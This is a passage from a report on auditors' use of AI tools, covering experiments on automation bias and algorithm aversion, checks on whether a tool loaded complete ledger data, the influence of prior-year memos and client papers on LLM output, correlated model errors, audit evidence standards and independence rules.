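| Human specialists | $22.13 million | $19.81 million |
| AI system | $19.94 million | $11.20 million |

When the bank's method was more structured, seniors who had contradicting evidence from the AI proposed adjustments about 43% smaller than those who had it from human specialists. The source of the evidence made no significant difference when the method was less structured.

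Algorithm aversion was more specific here than a general dislike of machines. The seniors rated the bank's evidence more highly when its method was structured, whether or not the firm's evidence came from AI. But higher ratings led to significantly smaller adjustments only in the AI group. The researchers infer that the AI source changed how auditors used the bank's evidence without changing how good they thought it was.

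They also tested other explanations. Seniors in both groups agreed to a similar extent that their firm regarded the source as credible. Those in the AI group worried more about the source's expertise and thought its evidence was less likely to persuade the bank to adjust, but the result held when the researchers controlled for these differences.

The study's main weakness is that its result depends on which participants were excluded. The researchers received 199 complete responses from experienced seniors and dropped 29 because those seniors misremembered either the source of the evidence or the bank's method. They dropped 12 of the 47 people who had the AI and the structured method, but only three of the 50 who had the specialists and the less structured method. The published analysis found that the source mattered more when the bank's method was structured (p = 0.02), but this interaction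 was no longer statistically significant with all 199 included (p = 0.16). Both p-values come from one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so make significance easier to reach when the difference is in that direction.

The researchers dropped inattentive participants because they add noise, which is reasonable. But dropping people from one group at four times the rate of another can also create a difference between the groups. The experiment is decent evidence that auditors can discount a sound objection because it came from a machine. The 43% fall in adjustments is not a reliable guide to the size of the effect in practice, especially as only 4% of the seniors had worked with AI on an audit.

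The wholesaler's finance director also uses a structured method, applying fixed loss rates to debts grouped by age. Suppose the audit firm's AI estimates that the housebuilder will fail to pay 80% of its debt. An auditor might give the wholesaler's neat table too much weight against that estimate, even though its rates come from three good years.

### Descriptions that change how much auditors rely

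Two members of the same research team, Jenny Ulla and Benjamin Commerford, later compared two kinds of algorithm instead of comparing machines with people. A learning algorithm updates its estimates as it receives new information, while a static one keeps the same method. *Study* (Gies College of Business, 2025) describes two experiments. In one, experienced auditors evaluated a client's valuation of a patent. In the other, people with business degrees, recruited online, took the role of company managers and estimated a patent's value.

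Both groups were more willing to rely on the learning algorithm than the static one when the value was hard to estimate, but the difference was much smaller when there was less uncertainty. A learning algorithm may well be better at uncertain estimates, so this preference isn't evidence of over-reliance. But it is awkward for a firm that tests tools before approving them, because a learning algorithm, unlike a static one, may have changed since the test. Auditors also seem to favour the learning algorithm most when they would find it hardest to tell that its answer was wrong.

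Ulla advises firms to describe their systems carefully, because the description changes how much people rely on them. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* covers an experiment in which a tool's description had a more worrying effect.

The 84 external auditors in that experiment assessed how reasonable a client's valuation of a business unit was. The valuation supported goodwill, the amount a company pays for a business beyond the value of its identifiable assets. If the unit's value falls too far, the company must write the goodwill down. Management had concluded that no write-down was needed, but the researchers had planted errors and inconsistencies in the case that implied the valuation was too high.

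In one experiment, researchers told some auditors that the engagement partner thought earlier audits had been too sceptical, and others that the partner thought them not sceptical enough. They also described the auditors' analytics tool as either more or less sophisticated than others on the market. Auditors who believed the partner wanted less scepticism and their tool was sophisticated gave too much weight to evidence supporting the client's valuation. The effect did not appear when auditors were told the same tool was less sophisticated. When the partner wanted more scepticism, the tool's description made no difference.

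The researchers call this a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality spreads to unrelated ones. They argue that a sophisticated tool led auditors to expect a more favourable rating from the partner for reaching the answer the client preferred. If the auditors were evenly divided, each combination had only about 21, so other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the size of the effect. But the experiment suggests that a tool can distort judgement even when its output is accurate. A firm that introduces a tool as "the most advanced on the market" may weaken the scepticism of auditors who already feel pressure to go easy on the client.

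### Effects on the next task

Most of these experiments measure what people do with a particular output. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters instead propose to test whether using generative AI on one task makes auditors worse at the next. Their paper is a registered report proposal, which sets out hypotheses and methods before data collection, so it contains no results.

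The predictions rest on self-determination theory, a psychological theory that people are better motivated when they feel in control of their work, competent at it and connected to others. Holmstrom and Peters expect generative AI to reduce all three feelings, because auditors using it would make fewer choices, learn less from the work and ask colleagues fewer questions. They predict that auditors will then put less thought into later work, including work done without AI.

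They plan two experiments with about 120 participants each. In the first, junior auditors will either work through a set of loan-loss estimates themselves or watch a system like ChatGPT do most of the work and document the outcome. Everyone will spend the same total time on the task. The auditors will then answer questions about their motivation and take a short reasoning test.

In the second experiment, more senior auditors will do the same task and then assess the loan-loss allowance of a different client without AI. That case will contain obvious problems and others that an auditor can find only by connecting separate facts, such as the returns on one type of property and price changes in one region. The software will record how long each auditor spends on each piece of information. To test whether any lost motivation can be restored, the experiment will have some auditors first rank reasons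 for finding work rewarding.

The prediction could be wrong, because automation might free auditors to think harder about what comes next. Skitka's experiment gives a little evidence against this. Students with the aid were no better at following the moving target than students without it, and they found the session just as difficult. But they were doing all their tasks at once, whereas an auditor who finishes one balance early can use the time on another. If Holmstrom and Peters are right, a firm could test a tool on bad debts, find no fault with it and never notice that its auditors had become worse at checking provisions.

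### Why the same auditor can err both ways

Commerford and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on other people's advice as tasks became more complex, and the patent experiments suggest the same is true of advice from learning algorithms. Yet in Skitka's experiment, students who found the task less difficult tended to make more commission errors. Both findings can be right, since someone may accept an answer because they don't feel able to judge it or because it seems too routine to need judging. The wholesaler's auditor might accept an answer about the housebuilder's debt for the first reason and 400 automatically matched delivery notes for the second.

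People also seem to follow a machine more readily when they feel it has taken over responsibility. In Skitka's aided group, this feeling correlated with omission errors at 0.44 and with commission errors at 0.66, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in simulated flights, making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This may only mean that careful pilots also feel responsible. Either way, reminding staff in the audit manual that they remain responsible is unlikely to do much by itself.

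Fear of blame can make auditors more or less likely to accept a tool's output. A senior who accepts the output of an approved tool can point to the firm's approval if it proves wrong, while one who overrides the tool has only their own reasons, so accepting is safer. But if the output contradicts the client, accepting it means defending a machine's estimate to an annoyed finance director, and the seniors in the loan-loss experiment expected such evidence to be less persuasive. The stakes also matter. In 1997, James Boatsman, Cindy Moeckel and Buck Pei studied how a decision's consequences affect auditors' use of decision aids.

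How much auditors rely on a tool may depend more on the client's preferred answer than on any general attitude to machines. In the loan-loss experiment, auditors gave too little weight to an AI that disagreed with the client. In the goodwill experiment, a sophisticated tool made it easier for auditors to agree with the client. These results look like algorithm aversion and misplaced confidence in technology, respectively, but both made auditors more likely to accept management's figure.

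This suggests that auditors will tend to discount a tool's output when it contradicts the client's accounts and accept it when it supports them. Neither experiment tested this directly, because neither varied whether the output agreed with the accounts. It is still a reason for caution when a firm treats a high number of rejected outputs as a sign of scepticism. If nearly all the rejected outputs are flags that would have led to adjustments, the auditors may not be sceptical enough.

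The case that time pressure affects reliance is more indirect, because none of the experiments on auditors described here varied participants' deadlines. Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about competing tasks makes it likely that busy auditors check less, and the auditor who works backwards from a sample size may be doing so to fit a budget. But a deadline need not always make auditors rely more on the tool. An auditor in a hurry may well accept a drafted memo because it saves work and reject a flag on the housebuilder because it creates more, since both choices allow them to close the file.

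### From students and online samples to audit teams

The students' error rates are not a sound estimate of auditors' error rates. A student in the simulator had about ten seconds to react to a gauge and earned course credit regardless of performance. An auditor can spend days on an estimate, ask for more documents and consult a specialist, and could damage their career by getting it wrong. On the other hand, the students could check the aid against reliable gauges, and most audit evidence is less conclusive than those gauges were.

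Pearson, Dror and colleagues, in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), asked 295 people recruited online to judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with guidance that was wrong half the time. Some participants were told the guidance came from an AI, and others that it came from people. On the 40 faces where the guidance was wrong, the AI group followed it 17.9 times on average and the human group 16.7 times. Overall, the supposed source made no significant difference to how often people followed the guidance or how accurate they were.

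When people received wrong advice, they agreed with it over 40% of the time (17.9 errors in 40), but the advice probably caused only four or five of those errors. People in an earlier study who had no guidance were right about 67% of the time, which would mean about 13 mistakes in 40. Similarly, an auditor who agrees with a tool's mistaken rating may have relied on it, or may have reached the same wrong view alone.

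The face-judging study found no difference between AI and human guidance, but this does not refute the loan-loss experiment, where the source mattered only when the opposing evidence looked strong. The people judging faces had no client, no opposing case and no bonus for accuracy. However, their poor descriptions of their own behaviour do seem relevant to auditing. Those who claimed to have used the guidance every time gave answers that matched it on only 49.7 of the 80 faces. An inspector who asks auditors how much they relied on a tool should not put much trust in the answer.

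Medical studies offer a closer comparison because they test professionals on work that resembles their own. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong suggestions from a decision-support system made radiologists at all levels of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, although less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the suggestions. This makes it hard to argue that professional training protects auditors from automation bias. Auditors may also find it harder than radiologists to discover their errors. A biopsy can later show that a reading was wrong, but an auditor may wait years to learn whether an allowance was too low, and may never find out.

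An audit's several layers of review, the usual answer to these concerns, may give less protection when the reviewers all read the same persuasive output. Suppose a senior, a manager and a partner each miss 40% of a tool's mistakes. If they do so independently, only 6.4% of the mistakes get past all three. But suppose instead that 30% of the mistakes are so plausible that everyone misses them, and that each reviewer independently misses one in seven of the rest. Each reviewer still misses 40% overall, but about 30% of the mistakes now get past all three.

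Skitka tested whether a second person reduces errors, using 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one person flew while the other helped monitor the instruments and worked through multiplication problems. On average, students missed 1.85 of six unannounced events (omission errors) and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions (commission errors). The second person did not significantly reduce either kind of error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also report no difference between teams and people working alone, although training people about automation bias did reduce commission errors.

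An audit reviewer has advantages that the second student lacked. Managers and partners know more than the people they review, come to the work later and have fewer distractions. They may also remember that the housebuilder missed payments last year. But both students in a pair could see the gauges, whereas a partner often starts with a finished memo and has to look for the payment records. A senior reviewer can also spread a bias instead of stopping it. In the goodwill experiment, the pressure to be less sceptical came from the partner.

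The experiments on auditors don't show how much review helps. The seniors in the loan-loss experiment only recommended an adjustment, and in a real audit a partner would consider the recommendation before putting it to the bank. A good partner might ask why the adjustment was so much smaller than the firm's own evidence supported. An experiment with whole teams could test whether partners would still ask when that evidence came from an AI.

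Reviewers also depend on the working papers to show what the senior looked at, and those papers may be less reliable than they seem. When the pilots in the study by Mosier and colleagues later explained their decisions, they tended to "remember" cues that they expected but that had not been there. A senior who writes up the bad-debt test a week later could sincerely but wrongly record that the housebuilder's payments supported the memo. The manager would catch the error only by opening the bank records.

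## Checking what data the tool used

A manager who checks a senior's memo against the bank records also needs to know whether the tool read those same records. The auditor should be able to see which records the tool read, where they came from, what it left out and how any of the data changed before the tool used it.

### From the ledger to the tool

Records pass through as many as five steps before a tool produces its output: source, extraction, mapping, filtering and retrieval.

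The source is the system or person that supplied the records. A company may keep a live ledger, a test copy and several saved versions, and someone can easily hand over a version that predates the finance team's last year-end adjustments. One sign of this is a closing balance that disagrees with the trial balance, the list of account balances from which the company prepares its accounts. Outside information that reaches the auditor through the company may have been altered on the way. The finance director of the invented tile wholesaler might download the bank's list of receipts into a spreadsheet and delete a line before passing it on. The spreadsheet would look complete, so the auditor has to compare it with a statement that came straight from the bank.

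Extraction copies records from their source, using data connectors to pull lines from a ledger and optical character recognition to turn scanned pages into text. The FRC lists both among the components that can leave a system working with incomplete or erroneous information. If a connector fails partway through, or skips a branch that nobody added to its settings, the extract has fewer lines than the ledger. An Excel worksheet holds at most 1,048,576 rows, so a file with exactly that many is probably missing records. When the software misreads a digit on a scanned invoice, the lines often no longer add up to the total.

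Mapping specifies what each column of data contains. Suppose the wholesaler reissued the housebuilder's old bills in December, and the tool is mapped to count lateness from the reissue date. The £500,000 debt moves from the oldest group to the group not yet due, and at the company's loss rates the allowance on it drops from £200,000 to £2,500. The number of bills and the £10 million total still agree with the ledger, so the auditor has to open some of the bills and compare their dates with the tool's to find the mistake.

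Dates also go wrong when a tool set to the American date format loads a British file. The tool reads 3 April (03/04) as 4 March, and rejects 25 April (25/04) because there is no twenty-fifth month. If every loaded entry falls in the first twelve days of a month, the tool has almost certainly swapped days and months.

Filtering removes records on purpose. A tool for testing journals may drop entries under £1,000, entries the ledger generated automatically, or pairs of entries that cancel out. Auditors often have good reasons for such rules, but a vendor's default settings can exclude entries that matter at a particular company. Six thousand entries of £900 add up to £5.4 million. An entry posted on 31 December and reversed on 2 January cancels out overall but still changes the year-end accounts. To spot such exclusions, the auditor needs the number and value of the entries each rule removed.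 If the tool can't report these, the auditor can run it again with the filters off and compare the results.

Tools built on LLMs often fetch documents while preparing an answer. In a common method called retrieval-augmented generation, the tool splits documents into passages, indexes them, searches for those that seem relevant to the request and adds them to the text the LLM works from. Because an LLM can process only a limited amount of text at once, much of a large folder may never reach it. The FRC warns that output may be deficient if the sources are incomplete or too poorly catalogued to be retrieved consistently.

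For example, a search about the housebuilder could find its email promising to pay but miss a letter from its lender, because the letter uses the parent company's name. The resulting memo might read perfectly well. The auditor needs to see which documents the tool searched and which passages it retrieved, and can then look for a document they know is relevant. If the lender's letter was not among the documents searched, someone failed to load it. If it was there but the tool retrieved nothing from it, the search missed it. Another warning sign is a question that brings up quite different passages when the auditor rewords it. No count can settle the matter as it can for a ledger, because nobody knows in advance how many relevant passages there are. (Retrieved material such as last year's papers or the client's drafts can also steer the answer, which is a separate problem from missing data.)

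### The missing subsidiary

In an invented example, a group of companies has 412,000 journal lines in its ledger for the year, and its auditor has set materiality at £5 million. An anomaly-detection tool loads 405,760 of the lines, scores each one and displays "100% tested". That percentage excludes the 6,240 lines, about 1.5% of the ledger, that never reached the tool.

The untested 1.5% of the group's lines all belong to one subsidiary, which the group bought in the spring and nobody added to the connector's settings. A random 1.5% might not matter much, but the tool has tested none of this subsidiary's lines, and their debits total £38 million, more than seven times materiality.

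To find the gap between the ledger and the data the tool loaded, the auditor asks the client to run a report directly from the ledger and watches it run. The auditor then compares the report's line count and total debits for each company in the group with the same figures from the tool.

| Company | Lines in ledger | Lines loaded | Debits in ledger | Debits loaded | Debits missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
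| Northern | 188,400 | 188,400 | £1,120m | £1,120m | £0m |
| Southern | 141,900 | 141,900 | £846m | £846m | £0m |
| Head office | 75,460 | 75,460 | £596m | £596m | £0m |
| New subsidiary | 6,240 | 0 | £38m | £0m | £38m |
| Total | 412,000 | 405,760 | £2,600m | £2,562m | £38m |

The comparison has to use total debits (or total credits), not the net of the two. Debits equal credits in every complete journal, so the subsidiary's lines add up to zero and the net total is zero with or without them. An auditor who compared only net totals might conclude that an incomplete file was complete.

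The breakdown by company also matters because an auditor could easily dismiss an overall shortfall of 1.5% as duplicates or rejected lines, but would find it much harder to ignore a company with no lines loaded. The tool's log of exclusions would not show that company's lines, because it lists only lines that the tool received and rejected, and the tool never received them.

The ledger report could have the same gap if the person running it selected only the three older companies. The auditor can check for this with a roll-forward, adding the loaded journals for each account to its opening balance and comparing the result with the closing balance in the group's trial balance. Suppose customers owed the group £61.0 million at the start of the year and the loaded journals add a net £2.5 million. The closing balance should be £63.5 million, but the trial balance shows £67.7 million. The £4.2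 million difference is what the new subsidiary's customers owe. It is below materiality, so an auditor who investigated only material differences would miss the £38 million of entries behind it.

Once the auditor has found the gap, they can load the missing lines and run the tool again, or test the subsidiary in another way. They should also find out which other tests relied on the same connector.

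### What the evidence standards require

ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, requires auditors to consider whether the information they use is relevant and reliable. If the company produced the information, the auditor must evaluate whether it is reliable enough for the audit's purposes. Where necessary, this includes getting evidence that the information is accurate and complete, and checking that it is precise and detailed enough. The group's auditor therefore cannot assume that a file is complete because the software accepted it.

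The IAASB is revising ISA 500 together with ISA 330, on responding to risks, and ISA 520, on analytical procedures. The board approved the drafts in June 2026, published them in August and is taking comments until 15 December, according to its *Latest On Our Projects* (2026). The changes include a new definition of audit evidence to suit "today's digital environment" (IAASB, *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response*). The IAASB aims to issue the final standards in the last quarter of 2027, according to its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026). Auditors have to comply with the existing ISA 500 until the revised version takes effect.

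In the United States, the PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) revised AS 1105, on audit evidence, and AS 2301, on responses to risk. According to the PCAOB's website, the amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so companies that use the calendar year will first be audited under them for their 2026 accounts. The amendments do not address matters specific to AI, but AS 1105 covers all audit evidence, including data that an AI tool has analysed.

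Under AS 1105, an auditor who uses information the company produced should test its accuracy and completeness, or test the company's controls over them. The auditor should also evaluate whether the information is precise and detailed enough. The relevance of evidence depends partly on its level of detail. For home loans valued using the property that secures them, the PCAOB suggests that local home sales data would probably be more relevant than data that mix homes with commercial buildings.

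The amendments added paragraph .10A, on electronic information that the company received from outsiders and passed to the auditor, such as purchase orders or cash receipts. The auditor should understand where the information came from, how the company handled it and what kinds of changes it made. The auditor should then test whether the company modified the information and evaluate the effect, or test the controls over receiving, maintaining and processing it. In the PCAOB's examples, changing dates from the European to the American format may not make the information less reliable, but deleting records or improperly altering amounts does.

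Audit firms found this paragraph hard to apply. In its *Letter to the PCAOB Requesting Deferral of the Effective Date* (2025), the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents them, asked for a delay and clearer guidance. The PCAOB kept the date but eased the testing requirement through its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025). Auditors may now skip the separate test if they conclude, from the risks and the work already done, that there is no more than a remote possibility that a modification has made the information unreliable. They must still understand the information's source and how the company handled it.

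Under AS 2301, when a test of individual items turns up some that need investigation, the auditor should determine whether they indicate misstatements or weaknesses in the company's controls. An auditor who has tested only selected items should also consider whether there is a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement in the untested items, and do further work if there is. The group's auditor thought every item had been tested, but 6,240 lines from a newly acquired company had not been, and it would be hard to argue that those lines could not contain a material misstatement.

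The PCAOB's 2024 release reports that, before the amendments took effect, inspectors found that some auditors who used data analysis had not properly evaluated the reliability of company data or the items that their tests identified. More recently, inspectors have criticised firms for using AI to test journal entries without documenting what data it used, according to an article from CalCPA, a professional body for accountants in California. The article doesn't cite a particular inspection report.

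### Why testing every item may prove little

Even if the tool had loaded all 412,000 lines, "100% tested" would describe only how many lines it examined, not how likely the test was to find an error in any one of them.

When the PCAOB consulted on its amendments, some respondents asked whether an auditor needs to do more if software compares every invoice with the quantity shipped and finds no differences. The board declined to give a general answer because circumstances vary, but said the auditor may also need to examine a sample of information from outside the company, such as customers' purchase orders and cash receipts. If both the invoices and the shipping records come from the company, an employee who invents a sale can also invent a matching shipment, and comparing more of these records won't expose the fraud.

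Anomaly scores have a different weakness, shown here with invented numbers. Suppose 100 of the 405,760 loaded lines are wrong, each by £150,000 in the same direction. The tool flags 60% of the wrong lines and 2% of the correct ones.

flagged lines = (60% × 100) + (2% × 405,660) ≈ 8,173

Only 60 of the flagged lines are wrong, fewer than one in a hundred. The other 40 errors are among the 397,587 lines without a flag, and together they total £6 million, which is material. The tool has tested every line, but an auditor who investigates every flag perfectly will still miss a material misstatement.

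An auditor who samples 150 sales and checks each against the contract, the delivery note and the bank receipt learns a great deal about those 150, but they may not represent the rest. Testing the whole population removes that risk, but it doesn't make a weak test stronger. It is often sensible to use the tool to decide where to look, then gather stronger evidence on selected items, including some that the tool did not flag.

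### How much the auditor needs to see

For the data to be visible enough to check, a tool should give the auditor three things.

- A line count and total value, broken down by company or account, that the auditor can agree to a report from the ledger itself.
- A list of exclusions, with the number of records, their value and the reason for each group. It should include records removed by the auditor's own filters.
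- A link from each output to its source record. For a score this might be the journal number, and for a summary, the passage behind each statement.

In the FRC's worked example on board minutes, the tool gives each segment a fixed identifier before the LLM summarises the minutes. The instructions require the LLM to cite the relevant identifiers for each part of the summary. These citations help the auditor find the passage quickly, but the auditor still has to read it to see whether it supports the summary. Some firms were already designing generative AI tools to record their source data when PCAOB staff interviewed them in 2024.

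Some auditors may object that showing all this would overwhelm them. Nobody can read 405,760 lines, and people may check thousands of records less carefully than a short list. Auditors may also worry about the cost of documentation. CalCPA's article reports that a PCAOB board member warned about inspectors who might expect firms to "turn over every rock" on AI models. Defending an AI procedure could then cost more than testing a sample by hand.

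This is a good reason to leave some information off the screen, but not to withhold it from the auditor. The reconciliation that exposes the missing subsidiary has five rows, and would still have five if the ledger were ten times as long. Links to further detail take up little space. The audit file doesn't have to contain every record either. In the FRC's example on contract review, the audit team records how it used the tool, which contracts the tool selected and why, and what testing followed, while the firm keeps the remaining documentation centrally.

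Auditors can also investigate some exceptions in groups. The PCAOB gives the example of differences between invoices and payments that all arise from exchange rates, where the contracts allow for these differences and the company has accounted for them properly. Grouping may not be appropriate if the exceptions have nothing in common.

The objection is stronger for exclusions. A reviewer who receives a list of sixty reasons and thousands of small items will probably sign it without reading much of it. Sorting the list by value would help. A firm could also set an amount below which nobody investigates individual items, provided someone checks their total. But a summary can also be too short. "1.5% of lines not loaded" is accurate but probably wouldn't worry anyone, so the screen should also show the lowest coverage for any one company, which in this example is 0%.

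## Finding what else shaped the output

A tool can read every line of the ledger and still be heavily influenced by something else. Suppose the auditor of the invented tile wholesaler asks an LLM whether the bad-debt allowance is reasonable. The tool may give one answer from the bills, emails and payment records alone, and a different one if the folder also contains last year's audit memo, which is then preparation context.

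Data describe what happened at the company, such as who owes money and who has paid. Preparation context affects what the tool looks for and what it treats as normal. The same document can be either. Last year's memo is data if the auditor asks which loss rate the company used last year, but preparation context if the auditor asks whether this year's rate is reasonable. Agreeing the tool's totals to the ledger won't reveal preparation context, because no data is missing from the totals.

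### Where it comes from

An LLM's input is a single text containing the designers' instructions, any attached or retrieved documents, and the auditor's question. Any part of that text can affect any word of the answer, and there is no firm boundary in it between evidence about a debt and someone's earlier opinion of that debt. The auditor may see only the question and the answer.

The table lists six sources, with invented examples from the wholesaler's audit.

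| Source | Example | Who can tell the auditor about it |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' prompts | An instruction to "keep the memo to one page" squeezes out the housebuilder's missed payments | The firm's technology team or the vendor |
| Firm-set thresholds | The tool searches the news only for customers owing over £600,000, so it skips the housebuilder, which owes £500,000 | The firm's methodology team |
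| Last year's memo | It describes the housebuilder as "slow but reliable" | Last year's audit team |
| Retained memory | In the spring, a colleague told the tool that management's loss rates were cautious, and the tool adds this note to every later session | Whoever controls the tool's memory settings |
| The client's AI-drafted papers | The finance director's LLM writes a paper defending the 40% rate, and the auditor's tool follows its argument | The finance director |
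| A shared model | The company and the auditor use products that run on the same LLM, and both misread the same guarantee | The two vendors |

Sensible instructions shape the output too. In the FRC's worked example on board minutes, the designers prompt the LLM to structure its summary around the headings in the minutes and to include a matter if its relevance is uncertain. Including uncertain matters guards against omissions, but following the headings gives the company's secretary some influence over the auditor's summary, because a breach of a loan condition recorded under "any other business" may end up in a minor section.

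Before it approves a tool, a firm can examine its designers' prompts but not what auditors will later type or attach, and the LLM's vendor may not share its training data.

In another FRC example, an auditor uploads a prior-year memo as background for a task, but some of its description of the company is out of date. The memo changes which information the tool prioritises, and the output leaves out important considerations. This error is hard to spot because every statement in the output may be true. At the wholesaler, the tool might write accurately and at length about several small debtors but give one line to the housebuilder, which last year's team had stopped worrying about.

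The FRC adds that supporting information may influence the tool more when it is in a structured format. If so, a tidy memo from last year could outweigh a disorderly folder of this year's emails, even though the emails are better evidence.

KPMG's trial of AI agents on a listed company shows that firms already supply this sort of material. Staff gave the agents information about the company's business and previous audits, according to The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026). This was reasonable, because a new member of the team would get the same briefing. But when KPMG says the AI sometimes asked better questions than its accountants, an outsider can't tell how much came from the agents' analysis and how much from the briefing.

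Rakesh Shaunak, chief executive of the accounting firm MHA, told City AM in *AI-enhanced deception* that finance teams increasingly use AI to draft explanations, summaries and technical position papers, including preliminary assessments of accounting treatments. He had not seen a widespread increase in clients deliberately supplying false data. But even an accurate position paper is written to support management's answer, and if an auditor uploads it as background, the tool may start from management's argument.

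### Anchoring in auditors and in models

Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to stay too close to a figure the person has already seen. Edward Joyce and Gary Biddle tested it on practising auditors in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Probabilistic Inference in Auditing* (1981). They asked some auditors whether significant fraud by executives occurred at more than 10 in every 1,000 audited companies, and others whether it occurred at more than 200. Neither figure was evidence of the actual rate, but the auditors' own estimates then averaged about 17 per 1,000 in the first group and about 43 in the second.

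William Kinney and Wilfred Uecker studied a task closer to ordinary audit work in *Mitigating the Consequences of Anchoring in Auditor Judgments* (1982). They asked auditors how far a company's figure could move before they would investigate it. The client's unaudited figure influenced the limits the auditors set, even though those limits were meant to test that figure.

LLMs behave similarly. Jiaxu Lou and Yifan Sun, in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), put suggestive hints into questions and found that the models' answers shifted with them. Telling a model to ignore the hint or to reason step by step was not enough to remove the effect. Supplying information from several angles worked better. This suggests that adding "disregard last year's conclusion" to an audit prompt is a weak safeguard, and that leaving the memo out or also supplying the evidence against it is better.

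These studies make it likely, but do not show directly, that last year's memo shifts an audit tool's estimates in live audits. The experiments with auditors show that people anchor on figures in audit tasks. The work on LLMs shows that models do so on general questions, though newer models may be more or less susceptible. The FRC's example of an outdated memo is hypothetical, and the report on KPMG's trial does not compare the agents' work with and without the briefing. A firm can test for the effect on its own tools.

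Some movement towards last year's answer is legitimate, because that answer is usually informative, but the auditor can mistakenly count it twice. Suppose this year's evidence alone points to an 80% loss on the housebuilder's debt, and last year's memo used 40%. A tool that gives the two equal weight produces 60%. The auditor, unaware that the tool has read the memo, treats the 60% and last year's 40% as independent opinions and settles on the midpoint, 50%.

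final rate = ½ × 60% + ½ × 40% = 50%

Last year's figure now has three-quarters of the weight. The allowance on a £500,000 debt is £250,000, although this year's evidence supported £400,000. Someone who knew what information the tool had used would not have treated its answer as a second opinion.

The auditor may then anchor on the tool's draft as well, which is one reason why it matters who gives their view first.

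### When the client and the auditor use the same model

Suppose the wholesaler's finance team uses an LLM to review a guarantee from the housebuilder's parent company. The LLM misses a clause under which the guarantee lapsed in December, so the team sets the allowance as if the guarantee were still in force. The auditor's tool comes from a different vendor but runs on the same LLM, and it misses the same clause. The auditor becomes more confident in the allowance because the two systems agree, although a second reading by the same model adds little evidence to the first.

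Using a different model helps, but perhaps less than hoped. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of several hundred models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger, more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The questions were not about company accounts, so 60% is not an estimate for audits. But the finding makes it unwise to assume that two models' errors are independent just because the products have different names.

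The auditor's tool may also be biased when it assesses text that its own model wrote. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that LLMs tended to score their own summaries above those by other writers that human judges thought equally good. The better a model was at recognising its own text, the stronger the preference.

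Some of this preference may be deserved. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues used questions with checkable answers and found that strong models often preferred their own answers because they were better. But the models also tended to prefer their own answers when these were wrong. Longer reasoning before the assessment made this less common.

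This is in tension with the FRC's suggestion that an LLM can meaningfully review its own earlier output if the second prompt sets different priorities, though the FRC also sees value in using a different model. Different priorities probably help with omissions, since a prompt that asks only about expiry dates is more likely to find the lapsed guarantee. They may help less when the model misunderstands something and repeats the mistake whatever the prompt. For a client's AI-drafted paper on a material estimate, it is safer for a person to read the contract.

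An audit tool can repeat a client's mistake either because it has read the client's paper or because it uses the same model as the client. Withholding the paper prevents the tool from copying its argument, but the same model may still make the same mistake. Switching models doesn't solve the problem if the auditor uploads the paper, because the new model may still follow its argument. Someone therefore has to ask what the client wrote and which model the client used to write it. Finance directors may not know which LLM runs inside their accounting software, so the audit firm may have to ask the vendor.

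### What the independence rules cover

The IESBA's code of ethics has long addressed the self-review threat, which is the risk that an accountant won't properly evaluate an earlier judgement or activity, by themselves or someone else in their firm, that they now rely on. If the audit client is a listed company or another public interest entity, the code bars the firm from providing a non-assurance service that might create a self-review threat to the audit.

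In 2023 the IESBA revised its code to cover technology. The FRC's *Proposed Technology-related Revisions To The Code* (2022), a comment letter on the draft, supported additions on licensing technology and on technology-related services other than audit. The additions matter because a firm can now do a client's work by supplying software. If the wholesaler's auditor licensed the company a tool for estimating bad debts and then audited the resulting allowance, the auditor would be reviewing its own method.

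ICAEW's version of the technology revisions came into force on 1 July 2025, according to *Tech-Driven, Ethically Bound* (2025) by the law firm Kingsley Napley. The IESBA has issued a short explanation of how the code applies to AI, and practical guidance will follow. Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *Technology does not break the Code. But it does test it* argues that the framework can keep pace with technology without constant revision.

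The code is harder to apply to a shared commercial model. If the wholesaler and its auditor separately buy products that run on the same LLM, nobody at the audit firm has made the earlier judgement, so the definition of self-review doesn't obviously apply. The two tools' answers may still not be independent of each other, even if the auditor is independent of the client, and that problem falls under the rules on evidence and scepticism.

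Under another part of the code, quoted in the FRC's *Technical Advisory Group Meeting Minutes* (2025), a firm seeks the client's authorisation before using confidential information to develop technology. The FRC understands this to include synthetic or derived data that started from the client's records. One firm asked what happens if a client withdraws permission, since some tools cannot "unlearn" their training data. The code doesn't address this, and the FRC regards it as mainly a matter for lawyers. When a tool is trained on client data, traces of one company's accounts can shape its answers about another, and no document in the folder will show the auditor that this happened.

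Some firms had even read the FRC's ban on gifts from audit clients as barring them from accepting such permission. The FRC disagreed, but noted that paying for the data could create a business relationship.

On 16 November 2026, the FRC published guidance on sharing insights from AI and other technology with audited companies. *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the guidance covers passing insights to a company's managers or board and giving them access to technology to generate their own. The guidance explains existing requirements and adds no new ones. Wraight and *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* (Umesh, 2026) both note that the risk to auditor independence is greater when the work behind an insight is not part of the audit.

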